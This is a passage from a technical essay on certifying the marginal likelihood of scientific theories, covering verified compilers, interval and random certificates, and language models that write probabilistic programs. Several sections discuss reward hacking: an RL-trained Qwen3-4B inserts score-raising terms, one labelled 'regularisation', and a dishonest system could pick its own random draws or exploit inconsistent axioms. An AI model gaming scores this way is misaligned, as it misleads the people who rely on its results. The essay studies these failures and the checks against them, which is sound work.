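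Eberl and colleagues define their language over exact real numbers, so their theorem doesn't cover rounding. ProbCompCert generates code that runs in floating point. To connect this code with the mathematics, Tassarotti and Tristan added axioms to Coq under which every real number matches exactly one floating-point number and arithmetic is exact. They acknowledge that these axioms are false. There are at most 2^64 double-precision values and infinitely many real numbers, so no such matching exists, and the axioms make the logic contradictory.

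Tassarotti and Tristan give a decent reason for accepting this. Stan's own transformations preserve a program's meaning only if arithmetic is exact, so a proof has to assume something like that. They confine the axioms to one module, use them only where necessary, and think it unlikely that a proof would exploit the contradiction by accident. That is reasonable for proofs that people write, but much less so for those of an AI system rewarded for every proof that Coq accepts, because the list of axioms behind a proof would look the same whether or not the system had exploited the contradiction.

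Rounding can also change scores drastically. In double precision, the likelihood of 1,075 tosses of a fair coin rounds to exactly zero. Most systems, including the one by Bhat and colleagues, avoid this by working with logarithms, but logarithms don't help if the rounding happens before they are taken. Suppose a theory puts the probability of an accident at 10^−17 a day, and its program stores the probability of a safe day instead. That number rounds to exactly 1. When the program subtracts it from 1 to recover the probability of an accident, the result is 0, so a single accident in the data rules the theory out. In exact arithmetic, the accident would count heavily against the theory, but the theory could still outscore a rival.

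The theory itself also stays in the trusted base. In Stan, `normal(0, 0.01)` is a distribution with standard deviation 0.01. In the older language BUGS, the second number is one divided by the variance, so the same two numbers describe a distribution with standard deviation 10. If someone copies a theory from BUGS to Stan without converting the number, a verified compiler will produce the right density for the Stan program, but that program will not express the intended theory.

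## Checkable bounds on a theory's marginal likelihood

A verified compiler can give the right formula for a theory's score, but the formula often contains an integral that nobody can solve exactly. To rank two theories, though, it is enough to prove that one score lies above some number and the other below it. Certified counting can prove such bounds when every variable is discrete and the problem is small enough. A checker needs other kinds of certificate for continuous parameters, such as the bias of a coin, and for larger theories.

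### Ten cells for the coin

After eight heads in ten tosses, the score of the unknown-bias theory is the area under the curve t^8(1 − t)^2 between 0 and 1. Even if nobody could solve this integral, a checker could cut the range into ten cells of width 0.1, find the curve's lowest and highest values in each cell, and multiply each value by 0.1 to bound the area in that cell. The curve rises until t = 0.8 and then falls, so these values occur at the ends of each cell.

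| Values of t | Smallest possible area | Largest possible area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 (five cells) | 0.000027 | 0.000125 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.000098 | 0.000269 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.000269 | 0.000519 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.000519 | 0.000671 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.000430 | 0.000671 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0.000430 |
| Total | 0.00134 | 0.00268 |

The unknown-bias theory's true score is 1/495, or about 0.00202. The fair-coin theory scores 1/1024, or about 0.00098, which is below the interval. Ten cells are therefore enough to prove that the unknown-bias theory scores higher, by a factor of at least 1.37.

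The checker has to establish that the curve rises and then falls. An untrusted process can supply the slope in the form t^7(1 − t)(8 − 10t), which the checker can confirm by differentiating the curve and multiplying out. Without this formula, the checker could bound t^8 and (1 − t)^2 separately in each cell and multiply the results. But t^8 is smallest at the left end of a cell and (1 − t)^2 at the right end, so this method gives looser bounds. With ten cells, the bounds would be 0.00063 and 0.00575, which are too far apart to settle the comparison. Using twenty cells raises the lower bound to 0.00115, which is high enough to settle it.

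Interval bounds also solve the problem of rounding. If the checker always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, the true score stays between them.

A lower bound can leave cells out. The three cells from 0.6 to 0.9 alone give a lower bound of 0.00122, which is higher than the fair coin's likelihood. An upper bound has to cover every value of t, because the curve might be high in a cell that the checker skipped.

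Dividing the range of each unknown quantity into ten cells gives 100 boxes for two unknowns, ten billion for ten, and 10^d for d. An untrusted process can reduce the number by using small boxes only where the curve is high, but for most theories the number still becomes unmanageable as unknowns are added.

### Running a program on intervals

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, apply the same idea to whole programs. Their tool, GuBPI, replaces each random draw with an interval and carries the intervals through the program. Each combination of intervals forms a box, and running the program on a box returns a range of results and a range of weights. Summing the size of each box times its lowest weight gives a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, and using the highest weights gives an upper bound. The tool also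 uses these bounds to derive bounds on the posterior.

Their hardest example is a program about a lost pedestrian, who starts at a random distance of up to 3 km from home on a long road. The pedestrian keeps walking random distances of up to 1 km, each in a random direction, until reaching home. A step counter with a typical error of 0.1 km then shows a total of 1.1 km. The task is to infer the starting point from this reading. Nothing limits the number of these walks, so the program has infinitely many possible paths.

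GuBPI follows each path to a fixed depth and replaces the rest of the walk with some distance between zero and infinity. This is crude, but the total distance can only grow, so once a path has covered 1.6 km, the density of a 1.1 km reading is at most about 0.000015 per kilometre, however the walk ends. For a path of exactly 1.1 km, the density is about 4 per kilometre.

Two standard sampling methods gave clearly different answers to the puzzle. In 84 minutes, GuBPI computed bounds tight enough to prove that the samples from Pyro, a widely used probabilistic language, were wrong. The other method's samples were within the bounds. A standard statistical test of Pyro's sampler was still inconclusive after 32 hours. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) attributes the error to Pyro's undocumented assumption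 that every run of a program makes the same number of random draws.

GuBPI becomes much slower as the number of unknowns grows. It took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional model that mixes two normal distributions, and four hours on the two-dimensional version. It also sometimes can't find a finite upper bound. If a theory has an unknown noise level that could be close to zero, the density of a reading has no maximum, so a box that includes those noise levels can get an upper bound of infinity even when the true score is finite.

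The guarantee is a theorem about the method, so users still have to trust the program that implements it. On at least three of 18 test queries, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool that was also supposed to give guaranteed bounds. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. A separate checker could be much smaller than either tool, since it would only have to confirm that a list of boxes covers every possibility and recompute the range of weights in each.

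### Loops with a small remainder

Bounds are faster to compute when all of a program's variables are whole numbers. Zaiser and colleagues start with a puzzle about someone who throws a die until it shows a 6. Given that every throw was even, the expected number of throws is 1.5, because long games are unlikely to avoid odd numbers. A tempting mistake is to imagine a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6, which gives an answer of 3.

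The marginal likelihood is the probability of seeing only even numbers up to and including the first 6. Each throw ends the game with probability 1/6, continues it with a 2 or a 4 with probability 1/3, and contradicts the observation with probability 1/2. Adding up the games that end within ten throws gives a lower bound of 0.249996. The probability that a game is still going after ten even throws is 1/3^10, or about 0.000017. Even if all those games ended with a 6, the total would be at most 0.250013, so the two bounds closely bracket the exact value of 1/4.

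Their tool, Diabolo, does this automatically. It took less than a millisecond on the puzzle, while GuBPI took 156 seconds to produce the same bounds.

Bounding the expected number of throws is harder, because even a tiny remainder could contain extremely long games. Diabolo looks for a bound that shrinks by at least a constant factor on each pass through the loop. This requires solving a system of polynomial inequalities, and the exact solvers the team tried could handle only the simplest systems. Diabolo therefore sends the inequalities to IPOPT, a numerical optimiser whose solutions are sometimes slightly wrong because of rounding, and checks each solution using exact fractions. This is de Bruijn's division of labour on a small scale, since IPOPT can fail to find a bound but its errors can't make Diabolo accept a false one.

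The method worked on 37 of 43 test programs. For five of the other six, no bound of this kind exists. On the die puzzle, the method put the expected number of throws between 1.499 and 1.501. For a three-dimensional random walk, its bounds on an expected value were 9.4 and 685,000, which are correct but too far apart to be of much use. Diabolo also doesn't support continuous variables, negative numbers or multiplication, so it can't handle most scientific theories.

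### A certificate made of random draws

If a theory has hundreds of latent variables, cutting up their ranges is hopeless. A random certificate avoids this by using an untrusted neural network to propose likely values. Given the data x, the network defines a distribution q over the latent values z. The checker draws one z from q and computes its weight:

w = p(x, z)/q(z)

Here p(x, z) is the prior probability of z times the likelihood of the data given z. This is easy to compute once every variable has a value. The average of w over all possible draws is

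Σ q(z) × p(x, z)/q(z) = Σ p(x, z) = Z,

where Z is the marginal likelihood. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. This works for any q that can produce every possible z. If q misses some of them, the average is below Z, which does no harm in a lower bound.

Even a single draw gives a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative can reach 100 times its average at most 1 percent of the time, since otherwise its average would be higher. The checker can therefore claim that Z is at least w/100 and be wrong at most 1 percent of the time. For a general failure probability δ, the claim is

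log Z ≥ log w − log(1/δ).

At δ = 0.01, the last term costs 4.6 nats. (A nat is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm, or a factor of about 2.7.)

Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, used such bounds for networks of discrete variables. They point out that earlier methods based on other inequalities need more samples as the probability gets smaller, about 10^19 for a probability of 10^−20. Markov's inequality works with any number of samples, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound is close to the true value.

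For the coin, a factor of 100 is far too much. The lower bound would typically be around 1/49,500, too low to show whether the theory beats the fair coin's 1/1024. Gogate and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the loss. One is to compute k independent estimates, divide each by a smaller number α, and keep the lowest result. This bound fails only if every estimate is too high by more than a factor of α, which has a probability of at most 1/α^k. With α = 1.5 and twelve estimates, that probability is below 1 percent. If each estimate averages the likelihood over a thousand draws of t from the prior, the bound is typically about 0.00126, enough to beat the fair coin.

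Another method multiplies the weights of successive draws. After n draws it gives

log Z ≥ (average of log w) − log(1/δ)/n,

so a hundred draws reduce the cost from 4.6 nats to 0.046. The catch is that the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, unless all the weights are equal. If the network proposes t uniformly, the average of log w is −10, and the bound ends up near 1/22,000. If it proposes t from the exact posterior, every weight is 1/495, and a hundred draws prove that the score is at least 0.00193.

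A badly trained network therefore gives a loose bound, but not a false one. Similarly, a poor proof search may fail to find a proof, but the kernel still rejects invalid ones. The Predictor in Scientist AI lacks this safeguard when it assesses its own scores.

### Who draws the random numbers

All of this assumes that z is a random draw from q. Suppose the network's stated density for the coin's bias is 11(1 − t)^10, which strongly favours small values, and it reports t = 0.8. The density there is about 0.0000011, so the weight is about 6,000. Even after division by 100, the "lower bound" on the probability is 60. A random draw from this density would be 0.8 or more only about twice in a hundred million tries, but a network that chooses its own draws can report such a value every time.

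The checker therefore has to draw the random numbers itself, and only after the network has fixed q. A network given the random seed first could adjust q until the seed produced a lucky draw. The checker also has to count failed attempts, because someone who runs a test with a 1 percent error rate a hundred times and publishes only the best result has a good chance of reporting a false bound.

The network's reported probabilities for q must also add up to 1. If every reported q(z) were a tenth of its real value, all the weights would be ten times too high. Gogate and colleagues use distributions that are sampled one variable at a time, given the variables already sampled. The checker can confirm that the probabilities add up to 1 at each step without summing over all combinations of values.

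### Why upper bounds are harder

You can show that a score is high by finding some latent values that explain the data well, but showing that it is low requires proving that no such values exist. Satisfiability has a similar asymmetry, with short certificates for satisfiable formulas and long ones for unsatisfiable formulas.

Suppose a theory has 100 latent variables, each true or false with equal probability. The data have probability 1 under one combination of values and 10^−40 under every other. The marginal likelihood is then about 2^−100, or 8 × 10^−31, almost all of it from the one good combination. A checker that tries a million random combinations will almost certainly see a weight of exactly 10^−40 every time, so its estimate will be too low by a factor of about eight billion, with no variation between samples to reveal the error. A network that has found the good combination can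 propose it and raise the lower bound. If the network hasn't found it or doesn't report it, the checker gets no sign that its estimate is too low.

Interval methods can give upper bounds, but they have to cover the whole space. A cruder upper bound is the likelihood of the best possible fit, since an average can't exceed the highest value. This is sometimes enough to compare two theories without solving the integral. If the coin had landed heads five times out of ten, the best fit would be t = 0.5, with a likelihood of 1/1024. The fair coin has the same likelihood, so the unknown-bias theory could not score higher. In the example with 100 variables, the best fit has a likelihood of 1, so this bound is useless.

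### Sandwiching the score on simulated data

The random certificate has a counterpart that gives upper bounds. If z is drawn from the exact posterior, the average of q(z)/p(x, z) is 1/Z. By Markov's inequality, this ratio is unlikely to be many times larger than 1/Z, so its reciprocal is unlikely to be many times smaller than Z. However, drawing exactly from the posterior is usually as hard as computing the score.

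Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, get an exact posterior draw by simulating the data. The computer first draws latent values from the theory's prior, then generates data from them. If it drew many biases for the coin, simulated ten tosses with each, and kept only the biases whose tosses matched a given sequence, those biases would follow the posterior for that sequence. The latent values that produced a simulated data set are therefore an exact draw from the posterior given those data. In the example with 100 variables, if the good combination generated the data, the computer already has that combination.

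One draw in each direction is rarely enough, because the prior and the posterior are usually so different that the weights vary wildly. Bidirectional Monte Carlo moves between them in thousands of small steps. Each intermediate distribution is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power between 0 and 1. For the coin, the distribution at power 1/2 is proportional to t^4(1 − t). Running the steps from the prior to the posterior gives a lower bound that holds with high probability, and running them backwards from the exact draw gives an upper bound. The two bounds converge as the number of steps increases.

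Grosse and colleagues tested three kinds of model on simulated data sets of 50 points, each made up of 25 numbers. One sorts the points into clusters, one approximates the data with a few underlying factors, and one describes each point by ten yes-or-no attributes. The two bounds came within 1 nat of each other in every case. By Markov's inequality, the true score is then very unlikely to be more than a few nats from either bound.

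Because they knew the correct answers, they could test eight common marginal likelihood estimators. Only three came within 10 nats on the clustering model, and only one on the factor model, where another estimator was off by more than 1,000 nats. Averaging 25 runs hardly helped the bad estimators. Comparing several methods, as is standard, also gives only weak evidence of accuracy, because quite different methods can agree and still be far from the true value.

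In 2015, Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data, where nobody has an exact posterior draw. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) describes a partial substitute, the BREAD protocol, and its implementation in the probabilistic languages Stan and WebPPL. The protocol fits a model's general settings to the real data, simulates new data with those settings, and measures the accuracy of inference on the simulated data. It then checks that the algorithm behaves similarly on the real and simulated data. The protocol tests inference software well, but the rigorous bounds still apply only to the simulated data. If the theory is wrong, the real data may be unlike anything it would generate, which makes good results on simulated data much less reassuring.

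### Two lower bounds do not make a ranking

To certify that theory A beats theory B, a checker needs a lower bound on A's score that is higher than an upper bound on B's. In the coin example, a lower bound was enough because the fair-coin theory has no unknowns and its score is exactly 1/1024. Most scientific theories have rivals with latent variables of their own, so the checker also needs an upper bound on the rival's score.

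Suppose the certificates prove that log Z is at least −2,150 for A and at least −2,200 for B. A appears better by 50 nats, but B's true value could be −2,100. A dishonest system could produce a wrong ranking from two valid certificates by searching hard for explanations under A and proposing poor ones under B.

Simulated data don't fully solve the problem either. Grosse and colleagues scored each of their three models on data from all three, and the model that generated the data always scored highest, by 5.7 to 69.1 nats. Proving that it won requires an upper bound on the loser's score, but the simulated hidden values give one only for the winner, because they are an exact posterior draw only for the model that generated the data. The scores in this comparison had only guaranteed lower bounds, although the same method had been accurate wherever the team could check it.

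Competition could help where upper bounds are unavailable. Supporters of each theory could train their own networks and submit their best lower bounds for the checker to verify. A neglected theory would then lose only until somebody found a better explanation under it. The published ranking would still depend on how hard each side had searched.

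## Language models that write theories as probabilistic programs

Every certificate for a theory's score starts from an existing program. Until recently, statisticians usually wrote these programs, but language models can now write probabilistic programs from a description in words. This suggests a more direct way to address the opaque scores of Scientist AI. A language model could propose theories as code, and ordinary inference software, which anyone can rerun, could compute how well each one explains the data.

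### From a description to a weighted set of programs

Domke (2025) tried a simple version of this in *Large Language Bayes*. The user describes a problem in plain words, lists the data and names the quantity to predict. In one example, the data show whether it rained on each of 22 days, and the user wants to know whether it will rain the next day. It rained on only eight days, but the wet days came in runs, and the last three days were wet.

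A language model might turn this into either of two programs:

```
r ~ Uniform(0, 1)                   # chance of rain on any day
for each day:
    observe rain from Coin(r)
```

```
s ~ Uniform(0, 1)                   # chance that a day repeats the one before
observe first day from Coin(1/2)
for each later day:
    observe "same as the day before" from Coin(s)
```

In the data that Domke prints, 17 of the 21 later days repeat the day before. (His figure caption incorrectly gives 14.) By the formula for the unknown-bias coin, the first program has a marginal likelihood of 1/7,354,710 and the second 1/263,340, so the second gets about 28 times the weight. The first program gives a 0.375 chance of rain tomorrow and the second gives 0.78. Their plain average is 0.58, and their average weighted by marginal likelihood is 0.77.

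Domke's full recipe does the same with many more programs:

1. The language model Llama-3.3-70B writes 1,024 programs in Stan, which takes 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor.
2. The system discards the programs that don't compile.
3. Stan's sampler draws parameter values from the posterior of each remaining program.
4. A normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as those values serves as the proposal q, and random draws from q give an estimated lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.
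5. Each program gets a weight proportional to the exponential of its bound, and the final answer is the weighted average of the programs' answers.

The language model also supplies the prior over theories. It writes some programs more often than others, so nobody has to calculate a prior probability for each one.

| Problem | Programs that ran | Result of weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 93.8% | Chance of rain 0.793, against 0.573 unweighted |
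| Bias of a coin, three descriptions | 82.8% to 96.6% | Answers reflected the different descriptions |
| Three pollsters | 55.5% | One program took nearly all the weight, with no obvious gain |
| City temperatures | 71.9% | No obvious gain |
| Gold in a rod, 30 tests | 1.2% | Three programs took nearly all the weight |
| Gold in a rod, 150 tests | 0.4% | One program took nearly all the weight, and the answer clearly improved |

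Domke made up all the problems himself so that the language model couldn't have memorised them. His baseline is the unweighted average, and he judges most of the results by eye, so the evidence that weighting helps is fairly weak. For the gold problem, he had to generate 16,384 programs to get 71 that ran on the larger data set.

An earlier system, described in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024), revises its programs instead. It automates Box's loop, in which a statistician proposes a model, fits it, criticises it and tries again. The system criticises a model with a posterior predictive check, in which it generates simulated data from the fitted program and looks for differences from the real data. Records from the first rain program would switch between wet and dry about nine times in 22 days, while the real record switches four times.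 This difference suggests a program like the second.

Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) present a system called ModelSMC in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*. They tried it on data from neuroscience and pharmacology. ModelSMC keeps a population of programs, copies those with high weights, drops those with low ones, and has a language model write revisions using feedback on earlier versions. The programs are simulators that can be hundreds of lines long.

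But a simulator only has to generate data, and may offer no way to compute the probability of the observed data. ModelSMC therefore uses a pretrained neural network, TabPFN, to estimate the likelihood from simulated examples. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the correct weights as the population grows, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods. ModelSMC can handle richer theories than Domke's system, but its score again comes from a network nobody can audit.

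### One theory with two scores

Domke's scores are estimates of lower bounds, and the gap between a bound and the true value depends on how the language model happened to write the program. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, demonstrates this on a textbook example about the effects of coaching in eight schools. The theory is that each school's effect comes from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. There are two common ways to write that:

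```
effect ~ Normal(mean, spread)       # centred
```

```
z ~ Normal(0, 1)                    # non-centred
effect = mean + spread * z
```

The two programs express the same theory, so they have the same marginal likelihood. Xu compared them at 200,000 points and found no difference beyond rounding error. But in the centred program, a small spread forces all the effects close to the mean, while a large one lets them vary widely, which gives the distribution a funnel shape. A normal proposal can't follow that shape, so many of its draws land in the wrong places and the bound is loose. In the non-centred program, z is drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the spread.

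The true log score for the eight schools is −31.31. With 20 draws, Domke's procedure gives −31.33 for the non-centred program and −31.98 for the centred one, so the same theory gets 1.9 times as much weight in the non-centred form. On an artificial problem with 64 groups, the factor was 8.9. A cruder approximation, which many systems use by default, gave factors of 6.1 for the eight schools and up to 31.9 elsewhere. For some kinds of data the centred program scored higher, so always choosing the non-centred form would not solve the problem.

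With the cruder approximation, eight of the nine simpler rival theories outranked the centred program, although all eight have lower true scores. So valid lower bounds can produce a wrong ranking even without cheating.

Language models differ in which of the two forms they tend to write. Xu collected 360 programs from six models. Among the programs that clearly took one form or the other, Claude Opus 5 never used the centred form, GPT-4o-mini always did, and GPT-5.5 did about half the time. A theory's score therefore depends partly on which model wrote the program.

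To reduce score differences between equivalent programs, Xu rewrites each program using a fixed list of templates, checks each rewriting numerically, and keeps the highest bound. The highest of several valid lower bounds on the same number is also a valid lower bound. This method raised the centred program's bound from −32.12 to −31.33, almost the true value. Xu also tried using a statistical test to find equivalent programs and give them the same score, but the test could hardly distinguish a normal distribution from one with slightly heavier tails. It could therefore merge two different theories, which would be worse than scoring one theory twice.

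The templates resemble a kernel's rules of inference because there are few of them and a person can verify each one once. But they cover only this type of rewriting, and the bounds still come from random samples.

### All the weight on one program

In several of Domke's problems, a single program ended up with nearly all the weight. Small differences in log score can cause this, because a lead of seven nats means odds of about 1,100 to 1. Such a concentration is appropriate if one of the programs is true, but if all of them are wrong, the top program is only the least bad, and its weight can give a misleading impression of certainty.

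*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, including Domke, 2026) tested an alternative to weighting programs by marginal likelihood. A language model wrote 250 programs for each of three tasks, predicting US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfire. Each task used data from 20 counties for fitting and another ten for testing. Weighting by marginal likelihood gave one program at least 99.8 percent of the weight in every task.

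The alternative, stacking, chooses the weights that best predict each observation from the others. It divided most of the weight between two programs in each task, and it predicted the ten test counties about as well as the original weights did. For hurricanes, the log scores were −5.98 for the original weights and −6.00 for stacking, even though stacking gave almost no weight to the program that originally had all of it. Because two different choices of theory predicted about equally well, the data can't have justified near-certainty about either.

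Three tasks with ten test counties each provide little evidence about stacking in general. Stacking weights also measure how useful a theory is in a mixture, not how probable it is. Bhide and colleagues again rely on lower bounds when they stack theories, so Xu's objection could apply here too.

### When the score becomes a reward

In the work described so far, the language model was not trained to raise the scores. Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs with high marginal likelihoods. The data were three coin tosses, which have only eight possible sequences, so the team could check whether a program's probabilities for them added up to 1.

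By the fifth training step, some of the sampled programs in both runs failed this test. A few received log scores between 7 and 20, which would mean that the observed tosses had a probability of over a thousand. The most common trick was to insert a term that raised the score. One program labelled this term "regularisation", the name of a standard statistical technique. In the two runs, 4.6 and 3.6 percent of valid programs used the construct for adding such terms, whereas less than 1 percent showed any exploit in untrained models. These shares are small, but training lasted fewer than 30 steps.

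The remedy comes closer to a kernel than anything else in this area. In the team's restricted language, a program must observe each data point exactly once, and it can't add arbitrary terms to its score or use distributions that don't add up to 1. The team proves that every program that follows these rules defines a proper probability distribution over the data. A checker can apply the rules to the program's text without running it. The team also built SafeStan, a prototype that applies similar rules to Stan.

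The restrictions exclude some legitimate theories. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, talks and public collections, and had a language model try to translate them. About 62 percent needed no changes or only mechanical ones, and the team confirmed these translations by running both versions. The most common obstacles were priors that don't integrate to 1 and hand-coded mixtures of distributions. The team expects handling both to raise the share to 79.5 percent.

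SafeStan is designed to ensure that a score belongs to some theory. It does not check that the theory matches the description or that the inference software computes the score accurately.

### Programs that run but are wrong

According to *RefineStat* (2025), language models often write flawed statistical programs, partly because the programming languages keep changing. Its system blocks some errors, such as distributions with invalid parameters, while the model is writing, but other errors don't stop the program from running.

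Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often this happens. They gave nine language models short descriptions of nine kinds of problem and asked each model for 45 programs. Depending on the model, 74 to 100 percent of the programs ran, and 15 to 47 percent of those were statistically wrong when compared with a program known to be correct. A typical error was using a normal distribution for data with extreme outliers. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns finite numbers, caught none of the wrong programs.

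The team then planted errors in correct programs to see what would detect them. A set of standard statistical checks, including posterior predictive checks, found 88 percent of the errors when it could compare a program with the correct one, and 62 to 78 percent when it couldn't. Seven of the more capable language models repaired 84 percent of their own faulty programs when they received the results of these checks, 46 percent when they were told only that something might be wrong, and 36 percent when they were told that all the software tests had passed.

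These checks compare a program with the data but not with the description. If the description doesn't mention outliers, a program with a normal distribution may be a faithful translation and still fit badly. An unfaithful translation can also fit well. One program might make stress the cause of insomnia and another make insomnia the cause of stress, and both could predict the same survey results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no check based on predictions can tell such programs apart. As with formal statements in Lean, somebody has to read the program and compare it with the description.

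*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) tests AI agents in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. For example, a force may periodically reverse, or the agent may be unable to see some of the particles. An agent runs experiments over several rounds, then submits an explanation in words and a Python function that predicts how particles move. The function gets a score for its prediction error, and another language model grades the explanation against a rubric written by people. To pass, an agent has to do well on both.

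| Model | Average explanation score | Typical relative error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |

GPT-5.5 was one of the two strongest of the eleven models tested. It predicted more accurately than the other but passed fewer worlds. After four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving, but its explanations hardly did. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the parameters.

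Good code is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation, even when the same agent wrote both. Neither score is based on comparing the explanation with the code, so an agent could describe an invisible particle and submit a function without one. That comparison is the important one if people are expected to trust a theory because its program scored well.

### Words that fit several programs

Sometimes no translation is the correct one. In one of Domke's coin problems, the user sees that a penny is quite bent and feels "pretty sure" that its bias isn't 0.5, but can't tell in which direction. The coin then lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin gives that sequence a probability of 1/1,048,576. Here are three programs for "bent", each of which leaves the direction open:

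| Prior for t, the probability of heads | Marginal likelihood | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability | 1/404,000 | 2.6 to 1 for bent |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/814,000 | 1.3 to 1 for bent |
| Density proportional to 1/√(t(1 − t)), highest near 0 and 1 | 1/1,150,000 | 1.1 to 1 for fair |

The verdict changes between the second and third rows, and the user's words are consistent with both. They also don't specify how much probability "pretty sure" should leave for a fair coin. If a language model wrote the three programs equally often, Domke's method would in effect average their scores and favour "bent" by 1.6 to 1. The figure would be different if the model wrote the programs in other proportions.

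Most theories stated in words leave much more open than this. "Animals learn from surprise" doesn't specify how to measure surprise, how fast the animal learns or how much it forgets, and each combination of answers gives a program with its own score. Such a theory has no single marginal likelihood until people agree on a program, or on a prior over programs.

A defender of explicit programs can reply that the disagreement is at least visible. A neural network's estimate of the probability that the coin is bent also depends on what "bent" means, but that meaning is buried in the weights, and the network returns only one number. With three programs, a critic can point to the line where they differ, write a fourth and run it. This reply is good when the programs are short and few, but less convincing when there are a thousand that nobody will read. It also doesn't help much with the eight schools,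 where two program texts look like different theories and it takes algebra to see that they are the same.

### The price in accuracy

Requiring a theory to be an explicit program can also make its predictions worse. Studies of how people and animals make choices are useful for measuring this effect, because researchers have fitted both handwritten models and neural networks to the same data. In a typical experiment, the subject repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards with different probabilities, and learns from the rewards. A model of the subject assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

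The usual measure is held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to choices not used to fit it. Small differences compound, as they do with Scientist AI's errors. Over 1,000 choices, a model that typically gives the actual choice a probability of 0.70 beats one that typically gives it 0.68 by 29 nats of log-likelihood.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched for programs that predict the choices of people and animals. They adapted FunSearch, an evolutionary method in which a language model keeps rewriting the most successful programs so far. On data from three species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models. Castro and colleagues also consider the programs readable enough to serve as hypotheses about how people and animals learn.

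A preprint version, from Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025), adds that a simple neural network significantly outperformed both the old models and the new programs, so the search had closed only part of the gap between the old models and the network. The search also depended on help from people, since prompts that described the data and suggested a type of model led to better programs than uninformative prompts did.

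*Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* presents evidence that the network's advantage doesn't come from its size. Across six reward-learning tasks, recurrent networks with only one to four units often beat classical handwritten cognitive models and matched larger networks. (A recurrent network updates a small internal memory after each choice.) Since so few units can capture the behaviour in these tasks, it can't be very complicated, and the handwritten models probably had the wrong form.

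One could write out the equations of such a network and treat them as a probabilistic program, with a prior on each weight. Software could then compute or bound the program's marginal likelihood, as it would for any other. The network's quantities don't each have a meaning, such as "learning rate" or "forgetting", although the researchers recovered some of that meaning by analysing how the memory changes over time. In these tasks, much of the accuracy gap may come from restricting theories to concepts that people already have, and only a small part from requiring theories to be checkable.

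Selecting programs by likelihood alone may also miss the right mechanism. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds evaluation steps that human modellers normally carry out, because earlier systems, such as the one by Castro and colleagues, selected programs mainly for how well they fit the observed choices.

At the other extreme, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took a large language model and trained it further on people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments. They reported that the resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models. Part of Centaur's advantage is its breadth, since a standard cognitive model usually covers one kind of task. No short program currently offers that breadth.

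Critics dispute the significance of this achievement. The subtitle of *Not Even Wrong* (2025) refers to "the Limits of Prediction as Explanation in Cognitive Science". A network with billions of weights can predict a choice without giving psychologists any theory of why the person made it, and nobody could write a useful prior for each weight. An accurate network can still help people who want explicit theories, because its held-out likelihood shows how much of the behaviour is predictable. A program that scores far below the network must be missing something, even if it scores higher than every rival program.

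## The ATLAS Higgs measurement and simulators without a usable likelihood

The programs that predict an animal's choices give each choice a probability. Many of the most detailed scientific theories, however, exist only as simulators, which generate data but often can't compute how probable those data were. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, analysed one set of collisions twice, first with an explicit likelihood for a summary of the data and then with neural networks instead of that likelihood. The difference between the results roughly measures how much the first analysis lost by using the explicit likelihood.

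### Twenty rows of nails

A ball dropped onto a board with 20 rows of nails bounces left or right with equal probability at each row, then lands in one of 21 slots at the bottom. Simulating one drop takes 20 coin tosses. Finding the probability of a given slot means adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end there, and the board has 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths in total.

This board has a shortcut, because a ball lands in slot 12, counting from 0 on the left, if it bounces right exactly 12 times. That happens on 125,970 paths, so the probability is about 0.12. Even if every nail had its own bias, one could work down the board, adding up the probabilities of arriving at each of the 210 nails from the nails above. This works because the ball's next bounce depends only on where it is.

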